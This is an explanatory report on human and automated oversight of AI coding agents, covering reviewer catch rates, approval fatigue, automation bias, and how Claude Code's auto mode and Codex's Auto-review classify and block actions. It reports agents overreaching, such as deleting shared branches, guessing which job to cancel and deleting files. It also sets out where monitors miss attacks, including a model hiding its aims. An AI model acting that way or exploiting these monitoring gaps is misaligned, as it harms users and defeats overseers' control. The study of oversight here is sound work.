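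Quality at the company doesn't seem to have dropped suddenly as a result. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, production incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The findings also come from only one company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools and enthusiastic management.

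Public code shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 open-source AI code repositories belonging to 224 organisations. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and this rate held steady. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap vanished after the researchers weighted the data by contributor. For people who operate fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their work was already reviewed less at the start, so agents can't account for the whole difference.

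Individual users often make a related choice to stop approving each step and interrupt the agent only when something looks wrong. Anthropic notes that Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so part of this shift may be users changing a setting to suit themselves. Interrupting takes less time than approving, but the runs users have to watch are getting longer. According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. An agent taking one action every five seconds would take 540 actions in 45 minutes.

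### How much work needs review to reach a target?

A company that wants to review less has to know which cases it can skip. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested one possible guide, the agent's own confidence in its answer. Sixteen AI systems worked through 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. If the stated confidence was high enough, the software accepted the answer. Otherwise the case went to a person. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

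R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is how often those are right, and h is how often the reviewed cases end up right.

Without human review, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of a development set right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. For the models to qualify for a reliability target of 76% on new cases, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's work but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. The published figures imply that about 84% of its unreviewed answers were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

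If each agent finished 100 cases an hour and the reviewer could handle 50, GPT-5.4 would send a third more requests for review than Sonnet 5, but its average request would take nearly twice as long (5.6 minutes compared with 2.9).

The exact percentages are less dependable than the general point. An agent may state only a few levels of confidence, which limits where the software can set the threshold. Two other systems were equally accurate, but the one with more informative confidence needed 61.9% of its cases reviewed, while the other needed 33.9%. The amount of review also rises quickly with the target, and at 85% people had to review over 90% of every system's cases.

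The weakest part of the calculation is h, the share of reviewed cases that end up right. Chatrath and colleagues assumed it would be 90%, whatever the workload, rather than having people review the cases. They also calculated the minimum h each system would need to meet the 76% target, which was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. If sending more cases to tired reviewers pushes h below a system's minimum, that system will miss the target despite the extra review.

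### Inside the AI companies

Companies that build AI agents run so many of them that people read only a tiny part of what the agents do. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week as potentially harmful. After further automated filtering, people read about 50 of these, or one in 2,000. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's reporting that between 1 and 10 in every 100,000 of its internal coding runs went on to further review.

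These reviews are mostly audits, since a transcript records actions the agent has already taken. A low share isn't alarming by itself, because many flags may be false alarms and most unflagged work is probably harmless. But the result depends heavily on whether the automated filters pick the right 50.

Reading every flag would take a large staff. At the finance manager's pace of 72 seconds each, 100,000 flags would occupy 50 people working full time. Reading the transcript of a long coding session probably takes about ten minutes, and at that pace the same number of flags would occupy more than 400 people.

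The companies publish much more about how many cases people review than about how quickly they review them. A reviewer who reads a flag within five minutes could still stop a running agent, but one who reads it days later can only help with the next run. To judge whether human review keeps pace, outsiders would need to know the typical and longest times from a flag to a person's decision, and whether the agent kept working in between.

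## How often do human reviewers stop a harmful action?

A reviewer who answers in time may still approve a harmful action. Whether an approval gate is worthwhile depends heavily on the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that reviewers stop. The earlier examples assumed a rate of a half or a tenth. In the largest direct test so far, published in August 2026, the rate was close to a tenth.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

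Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the test. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study that used Claude Code in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, a separate AI model that allows or blocks actions.

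| Who stopped the command | Commands | Share of 1,053 |
|---|---|---|
| The human tester | 143 | 13.6% |
| The automated reviewer | 937 | 89% |
| At least one of them | 943 | 89.6% |
| Neither | 110 | 10.4% |

The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the ones it caught. Six is a small number, but the difference suggests that people helped least with the commands that were hard for the software to catch.

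Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been approving prompts quickly from the start.

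In the earlier example of $20,000 actions, one in 200 was harmful and each review cost $5. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of the harmful actions prevents an average loss of $13.60 per action reviewed, so review is still worth its cost. It would only break even at a catch rate of 5%.

### Would people take more care with their own projects?

With 1,053 testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. A bigger concern is that paid testers may not behave like people with something to lose, because they lose nothing if a command deletes a folder in a test environment.

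There is some evidence that automation bias depends on who the reviewers are and what task they are given. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited online crowdworkers for tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Anthropic's professional testers probably fall between the two groups.

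In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 people who use coding agents, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so care with the finished code didn't reliably extend to the commands that produced it. The 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving six of the seven types without close review more often than the other respondents did.

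Developers who knew about the danger weren't more cautious either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how much people used agents. Warnings alone are evidently a weak remedy, though hearing about incidents is unlikely to make people careless. The survey can't show how often reviewers catch harmful actions, because it relies on self-reports from volunteers and actions approved without close review are usually harmless.

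Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. Users had chosen which kind of review to have and may have been doing different work, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the review. The sessions do show that serious harm gets past manual approval in real use as well as in the laboratory.

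Anthropic published these findings in the announcement that made automated review the default for most of its subscribers. It had a product change to justify, and it chose the commands, the setting and the comparison. That doesn't make the count of 143 wrong, but the experiment is best read as strong evidence that people often approve an obviously dangerous command during routine work, and weak evidence about the exact rate in any particular company. An independent repeat on developers' own projects would be more useful than a more precise figure. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

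### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and infers that many users approve without reading. The approval rate alone doesn't support that inference, because careful and careless reviewers can have nearly the same rate. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who catches every harmful prompt approves 99.9% of prompts, and a reviewer who never reads them approves 100%.

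The 3% of prompts that users reject is more useful as a baseline. If the testers rejected ordinary prompts at about that rate, they were four or five times as likely to reject the dangerous one, so some of them were reading the prompts. After 50 prompts, the rejection rate for the dangerous prompt was 5%, barely above the 3% expected if they were rejecting at random. The 3% comes from a different group of people, so the comparison is only rough.

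Other usage data suggest that many people would rather not be asked for approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and shouldn't be treated as a stable preference. A tool that uses past approvals to decide when to stop asking could therefore permanently allow actions that users approved only because they were tired.

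In code review records, fatigue is hard to distinguish from earned trust. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 repeat reviewers over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of their reviews to the latest tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient.

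Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains this, because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But they had no measure of the code's quality. If the agents' code improved, reviewers would also have approved more and commented less.

### Why do people reject plans but not prompts?

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, 13 times the rate at which they reject single commands. The same people use the same product in both cases, so a general unwillingness to say no can't explain the gap.

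One likely reason is that a plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so the user can compare it with what she wanted, while a command prompt usually shows one line of code. According to a review of permission designs, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and previews of file changes give the reviewer the most information, and the raw commands that make up most real approval prompts give the least. Even a short command can hide its effects. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Among the 290 reports of problems with agents and files that the paper examined, uninformative prompts played a part in 31 and automatic approval in 80.

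Wu and colleagues similarly found that developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve four types of risky action, including destructive commands. Seeing the concrete changes may help developers catch these actions, or careful developers may be more likely both to inspect changes and to reject risky actions.

There are several other explanations for the gap:

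- Plans may be wrong more often than commands, at least in the user's eyes. Two sensible people can disagree about a plan, but there is little to dispute in a command that lists files.
- Rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for a better one. It costs little at the start of a task, while rejecting a command interrupts work in progress.
- A plan comes up once, when the user is thinking about the task. Prompts arrive by the dozen while she is doing something else.
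- People who ask for a plan may be more careful to begin with.

Reviewers may also reject a plan without having noticed an error in it. In the earlier planning experiment, most participants trusted the flawed plans too. To isolate the effect of the wording, researchers would have to plant the same harmful action for every reviewer and randomly assign each one to see either the raw command or a plain description of its effects.

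An experiment that described each action in everyday language had much better results than Anthropic's, though it differed in other ways too. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions. Bad actions were common, and the session was too short for much fatigue. Some of the overreach was also mild, such as an unrequested call to check a flight, which 88% approved. Only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling.

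Reducing the number of prompts didn't make people stricter. Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, so they saw about 11 prompts instead of 18. They mostly set these rules to "ask me", then approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw everything. Yan assigned some of this group separately, so the comparison isn't fully random. Still, a company that reduces its prompts should check that people read the remaining ones. It can't rely on asking them, because participants felt in control under every design.

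### Automation bias among experts

A reviewer can fail by approving a command without reading it, or by looking at the evidence and then accepting the machine's answer over it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a breast cancer screening study in which 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

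| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got most of these cases wrong. The researchers invented the suggestions and gave them a far higher error rate than a usable product would have, so the figures measure how experts respond to bad advice, not how often hospitals make such errors.

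Pathologists in a different study resisted automation bias much better. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a rate of about 7% for automation bias in its purest form. Participants had first made their own assessment and were reluctant to change it when the AI's differed, whether or not the AI's was correct. This fits the earlier evidence on recording a judgement first.

In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people labelling data corrected the AI's mistakes less often when a correction took extra work. The report concludes that the size of automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. No single percentage describes it, so a company has good reason to measure its own.

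### Do people and AI decide better together?

At an approval gate, an AI system proposes an action and a person decides whether to approve it. Researchers have often tested whether such combinations do better than the person or the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

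On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone (Hedges' g = −0.23, a small loss). The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments that they cite used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
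|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment over the AI's, and that people who are worse at it overrule the AI when they shouldn't.

Those experiments mostly predate today's AI systems, and there were early signs that the loss might be fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. The 2024 team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies and pooling 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35).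 Only 171 of the results address the second comparison, and the studies varied enormously. Even so, the loss has now appeared in two almost entirely separate sets of experiments.

These averages mostly measure ordinary performance, such as accuracy or quality, so they don't settle whether a gate is worthwhile. A gate exists to catch the rare action that does far more harm than the rest. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if she stops one disastrous payment. But the results are evidence against having a person re-decide everything a stronger system has already decided. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the comparison was exploratory. In the refund task, the finance manager is most useful on the price increases.

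### How a company can measure its own review

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes conditions that a human review has to meet in software security, with an indicator for each. Nobody has yet tested the proposal as a whole, but it is easy to adapt to other work.

| Condition | Indicator |
|---|---|
| The reviewer can do the task without the machine | Share of planted faults she catches unaided |
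| She has enough time | Typical review time against the time available, and the length of the queue |
| She has the evidence | Missing fields in the records of past decisions |
| She judges before seeing the machine's answer | Share of decisions with an earlier judgement on record, and how often the two differ |
| She stays alert | Planted faults caught over time, and her override rate against the machine's known error rate |
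| She is independent of the team that runs the agent | Reporting lines and declared conflicts of interest |
| She can stop the agent | Time to a full stop in practice drills |

**Planted faults** measure the catch rate directly. The company slips requests that ought to fail in among the real ones, and the software makes sure that they can't take effect whatever the reviewer answers. The faults should resemble mistakes the agent really makes, since a reviewer who spots an absurd payment may still miss a plausible one. Reviewers should know that the company does this, but not when. The company also needs to keep changing the faults, or people will learn to recognise them. With n planted faults and a measured catch rate c, the 95% margin of error is roughly

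± 1.96 × √(c(1 − c) / n)

To know a catch rate near one half to within ten percentage points, the company needs about 95 faults.

**The override rate** is the share of proposals that the reviewer rejects or changes. If an audit shows that the agent is wrong 3% of the time and the reviewer never overrides it, she isn't catching anything. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) suggests watching for people who accept or reject every suggestion. A normal-looking override rate is weaker evidence, because she may be rejecting the wrong requests. The rate is

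o = e × c + (1 − e) × f

where e is the agent's error rate, c is the catch rate and f is the share of good proposals she rejects. Different values of c and f can give the same o.

**Review time** can reveal a problem before any harm occurs. In the coding experiment with silent defects, Dissanayake and colleagues found that people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time may have come from the work that spotting a defect creates. The measure has to cover time spent reading, not waiting. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the typical time from a pull request's opening to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because requests sat longer in the queue, while the number of comments fell.

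### One month of refund requests

Suppose the finance manager decides 2,000 separate refund requests in a month, and the company mixes in 40 deliberately faulty ones. She rejects 22 of the 40, or 55%. With a margin of error of about 15 points, her true catch rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

The reviewer stops 14 of the 20 faults planted early in her sessions and 8 of the 20 planted late. The drop looks like fatigue, but with so few faults it could still be chance. The company should keep planting faults for another month or two before it redesigns her schedule.

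An auditor checks a random 400 of the 2,000 genuine requests and finds 12 wrong, an error rate of 3%, which implies about 60 wrong requests in total. The manager rejected 50 of the 2,000, or 2.5%, but the auditor finds that only 30 of those were wrong. The other 20 customers were owed the money. The manager therefore caught about half of the errors, in line with her results on the planted faults. Her override rate seemed healthy because it was close to the error rate, even though she missed about 30 errors and blocked 20 valid refunds.

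The time records help explain this. A careful check takes her 72 seconds, so 2,000 requests need 40 hours, but the company has set aside only 20 hours. Her typical decision takes 20 seconds. Telling her to concentrate would not give her enough time to check every request carefully.

If 70% of the requests are double payments, as in the running example, software can confirm those against Stripe's records. That leaves 600 requests, which she can check properly in 12 hours. If all 60 errors are among them, one in 10 of the requests she checks will be wrong instead of one in 33, which may help her stay alert. The company should then plant another set of faults to see whether her catch rate has risen.

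### Who takes the blame for a missed error?

If one of the 30 errors she missed was a large payment to a fraudster, the obvious response would be to hold her responsible, because her name is on the approval. In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish named this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a passage quoted in the Straits Times article *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, she wrote that the human in a complex automated system may become, by accident or by design, a component that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the system malfunctions.

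When 86% of professional testers approve a dangerous command, as they did in the tests, the next person who does so wasn't unusually careless, and replacing her is unlikely to help. A company can judge an individual case fairly by planting the same request in the same queue, at the same pace, for several competent colleagues to review. If most of them approve it too, the fault lies mainly with how the company arranged the review.

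Someone should still answer for the outcome. Ghanem argues that accountability also works in advance, because people who expect to justify a decision take more care over it. Current rules also hold people and organisations responsible, and a company can't escape that responsibility by blaming its software. But Ghanem distinguishes the operator, who approves individual actions, from an accountable owner, who decides what the system is for, which actions may go ahead without approval and how much risk to accept. The owner answers for the result even when nobody reviews the individual actions. Approval by an operator who lacks the skill, information or time to judge a request shouldn't count as oversight.

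Drawing on their fieldwork, Passi and Singh similarly recommend that organisations assign oversight only when they also provide the time, training, authority and expertise it needs. They also recommend that organisations give people a right to the relevant records and an independent review after a failure.

A reviewer can reasonably be held responsible for what a competent person would have noticed in the time allowed. If the manager had 72 seconds and the evidence in front of her, and approved the fraudulent payment without looking, some of the blame is hers. If she had only 36 seconds per request because a director gave her 40 hours of work and 20 hours to do it, the director should have to explain the loss. Recording the director's name on the staffing decision before the month begins would raise the catch rate more than having the manager sign another 2,000 approvals.

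## When may an automated reviewer decide in a person's place?

The director who gave the finance manager 40 hours of work and 20 hours to do it might hand the approvals to software instead. The two leading automated reviewers, auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code and Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex, both check coding agents. The evidence for letting them take over routine approvals is fairly good. It is much weaker for serious, irreversible actions, and weakest where the reviewer has to work out what the user agreed to.

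### How auto mode reviews an action

Auto mode started as a research preview on 24 March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). When the agent requests an action, the software sorts it into one of three tiers, which Anthropic described that month:

1. **Harmless tools and the user's own rules.** Reading and searching files changes nothing, so these actions run at once. So do specific commands that the user has allowed in advance. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run whatever code it likes.
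2. **Edits inside the project folder.** These also run at once, because the developer can review them later through version control.
3. **Everything else.** Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go to the classifier, the model that does the reviewing.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the model examines the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions clear the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

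The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations, because a persuasive argument for deleting something could lead the classifier to approve it. It also removes the tools' output, which might contain hostile text from a web page. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse at spotting overreach. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

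When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In an unattended run, there may be nobody to ask. Anthropic originally ended such runs at that point, but under the current rules in its *Permission modes*, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working. This means a few false alarms no longer end a long run, but an agent that keeps overstepping has more chances to get a harmful action through.

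Claude Code now starts in auto mode by default on every plan when people use it in a terminal or in VS Code. It still defaults to manual mode for automated scripts and for organisations set up for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Claude Sonnet 5 has replaced Sonnet 4.6 as the usual classifier, so the error rates from March are for an older system.

### How Auto-review handles a request

Codex relies more on its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, commands can by default change files in the project folder and read most others on the computer, but they can't use the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains what happens when the agent needs more than that:

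1. The agent works inside the sandbox without any review.
2. When it needs to cross the boundary, for example to open a network connection or edit a file elsewhere, it requests approval.
3. Codex sends the request to a second agent, which decides only whether that action should run. This reviewer reads the exact request and a shortened record of the session, including the agent's visible updates and the tools' output. It can look up missing facts, but it doesn't see the first agent's private reasoning.
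4. If the reviewer approves, the action runs. If it refuses, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by another route. The agent has to find a much safer alternative or ask the user.

Codex interrupts the agent when the automated reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or ten of the last 50 it reviewed in the same turn. The user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action, which the reviewer also checks.

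OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about what an automated reviewer should read. If an agent cancels "job 123", OpenAI's reviewer can look at the search result that the number came from. Anthropic's classifier doesn't see that result, so it can't check whether the agent found the number or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation to keep hostile text out of the classifier's input.

Codex sends approval requests to the user by default, and users have to switch Auto-review on, according to a developer's blog post from May (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent*). In August, OpenAI added a start-up option that hands approvals to Auto-review (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*). Similarly, GitHub's AI reviewer can give an approval that counts towards a project's required number of approvals only after an administrator allows it, and the approval lapses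 if anyone then adds new changes (GitHub, 2026, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*).

### How often are they wrong?

Both companies have published error rates from their own tests. OpenAI's appear in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

| Test | Number of cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | 10,000 | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked |
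| Auto mode, real overreaching actions | 52 | 17% missed |
| Auto mode, synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Auto-review, synthetic overreaching actions | Not published | 9.7% missed (90.3% caught) |
| Auto-review, synthetic prompt injections | Not published | 0.7% missed |

The 17% is the most informative figure because it comes from 52 real actions. In each case, a Claude Code agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted, and either the employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. But 17% of 52 is only about nine actions, so the margin of error is roughly ten percentage points either way. Readers also can't use the two companies' overreach rates to rank their products, because one company's rate comes from real actions and the other's from synthetic ones.

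By Anthropic's figures, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 overreaching ones. Adding the second stage cleared about 810 of the 850 false alarms, but it also let through about five more of the overreaching actions.

False alarms matter less here than in human review because a blocked agent usually tries something else. They can still outnumber the justified blocks. If one action in 1,000 overreaches, then in every 10,000 actions the classifier would block about eight of the ten bad ones, along with 40 harmless ones. A person reading the blocks would find only about one in six justified, and might soon stop reading them carefully.

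OpenAI's best-known figures on Auto-review measure how often people are interrupted. In a sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after three it stopped and asked the user. People therefore had to answer three requests instead of 720. Trębacz and colleagues call the sample illustrative, and it doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were right. To test whether Auto-review approves the right actions, they needed synthetic cases, because ordinary work contains too few dangerous ones.

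### What later tests add

Auto mode has improved since March, at least against attacks. Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Some attacks in the second test were new to Anthropic, so the gain didn't come only from fixing known weaknesses.

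Another test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, covered 72 scenarios in which hidden instructions tried to hijack an agent. The testers ran each scenario ten times per model, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average when Claude models ran with no reviewer, so nearly all of the protection came from the models themselves. The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is more useful for judging a reviewer. About 137 of 720 attempts succeeded without Auto-review and 42 with it, a reduction of more than two thirds. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards, which may do better.

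Among the flagged production sessions described earlier, 2.4% of those with auto mode contained serious unrequested harm, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Harm counted as serious if it rated at least 7 on a ten-point scale, and auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of the sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions in either group. If those systems flagged trivial problems more readily in auto mode sessions, the share with serious harm would be lower even if auto mode prevented no harm. The comparison is encouraging, but the share of all sessions that ended in serious harm would be better evidence.

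### Why is consent the hard part?

An automated reviewer has to decide whether an action is dangerous and whether the user agreed to it. Danger is usually easier to recognise, because a mass deletion looks much the same in every project. Two cases from Anthropic's internal records show why consent is harder to recognise.

In one example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a software project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those whose names fitted a pattern. The user had, in a sense, asked for deletion, but may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Auto mode is designed to block this because the request was vague and the deletion couldn't be undone.

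In the other case, a user said "cancel my job". The agent searched the company's computing cluster, found the job with the most similar name and tried to cancel it. The user had authorised a cancellation, but the agent guessed which job to cancel, and that job could have belonged to a colleague.

Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. But in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous and then accepted something that only looked like permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't authorised the agent to overwrite the pull request's shared history. Approving one similar action earlier doesn't authorise later ones either. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its side effects.

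Anthropic has since made its rules on permission more specific. It says users can't lift some blocks at all, but can lift others by describing the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" permits a force-push, the command that overwrites shared history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. Users can also set limits in conversation, such as telling the agent not to publish anything before they have checked it. The classifier looks for these limits each time, but compacting a long conversation can erase them, so Anthropic advises setting a fixed rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

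The refund task has the same problem. The manager never named the 240 customers or said that a price rise counts as an overcharge. Under a strict reading of consent, the agent chose all 240 refunds itself, so every one needs her approval. Under a loose reading, her request covers them all, including the $4,200 refund to a new account. An automated reviewer couldn't learn from the conversation which she meant, because she hadn't thought about price rises when she wrote the request.

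### The case for handing over

The simplest argument for letting an automated reviewer decide is that software doesn't tire. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the people blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session, while the classifier showed no such decline.

Automated review also lets agents work with fewer interruptions. An agent that waits for a person at every boundary can't keep working overnight. Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its business plans complete about 25% more pull requests, although part of that difference may arise because keen users adopt it first.

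An automated reviewer can also check actions that aren't worth a person's time, such as the $200 action in the earlier cost rule. Suppose an automated check costs two cents, including the delay. If one action in 200 is harmful and the check catches 83% of harmful actions, it prevents an average loss of 83 cents per action, about 40 times its cost.

Perhaps the strongest argument for an automated reviewer is that people who are annoyed by permission prompts find ways to avoid them. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either run it with permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything. If the realistic alternative is no reviewer, an automated reviewer with a miss rate of 17% is a big improvement.

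Accidents in July 2026 fit this argument. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. The deletions happened most often when users had given Codex full access with both the sandbox and Auto-review off. The reports are too few to show how many deletions Auto-review would have stopped, but the sandbox alone should have prevented some of them.

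### The case against

Anthropic mostly compares auto mode with people in a hurry, and admits that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. Such a person would have to catch more than about 83% of overreaching actions to do better than the March classifier, and none of the groups tested on agents' actions came close. But those tests didn't include the people a company would most regret replacing, who are experienced engineers checking changes to their own live systems with enough time and the right evidence.

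The agent and its reviewer may also share blind spots. In auto mode, one Claude model usually reviews another. If the agent takes "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite history, a reviewer with similar training may read the phrase the same way. The misses over consent are consistent with this, though people misread vague requests too. A company could test for shared blind spots by comparing how well reviewer models from different developers catch the same agent's mistakes.

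A harmful step may never reach the reviewer. Auto-review examines only requests to leave the sandbox, so it would miss damage an agent does inside it, such as altering code that the user's other programs will later run. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review also isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its aims, since such a model could make a harmful request look innocent. They recommend separate monitoring for that risk, including monitoring of the model's written reasoning.

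Both companies warn against relying on these reviewers too much. OpenAI's testers found that Auto-review could be misled into approving commands it should have stopped, and the company doesn't expect such systems ever to offer firm guarantees. Anthropic tells users to use auto mode only for tasks whose general direction they trust, and not as a replacement for reviewing sensitive operations.

Finally, nobody can hold a classifier responsible, so the system's owner has to answer for its misses. At GitHub, it is fairly clear who that is, because an administrator has to switch approvals on. It is less clear when new sessions start in auto mode by default, because a developer sees a notice the first time but may never have decided to let software approve her agent's actions. A company should make that decision itself and record who made it.

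For decisions about people, the law may determine whether an automated reviewer can replace a human one. An automated reviewer can't provide the meaningful human involvement that the UK's data protection regulator describes, so if one replaced the loan officer, the refusal would be solely automated.

### Which decisions should still go to a person?

Anthropic's Claude Code team already divides its code reviews by risk, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術* (2026), a summary in the Japanese trade press. Every change first has to pass automated tests and reviews. A classifier then rates its risk:

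- **Low:** changes to documentation, or to features that only staff can use, need no human approval.
- **Medium:** ordinary product changes and some sensitive areas, such as the automatic updater, need one person.
- **High:** the riskiest code needs two.

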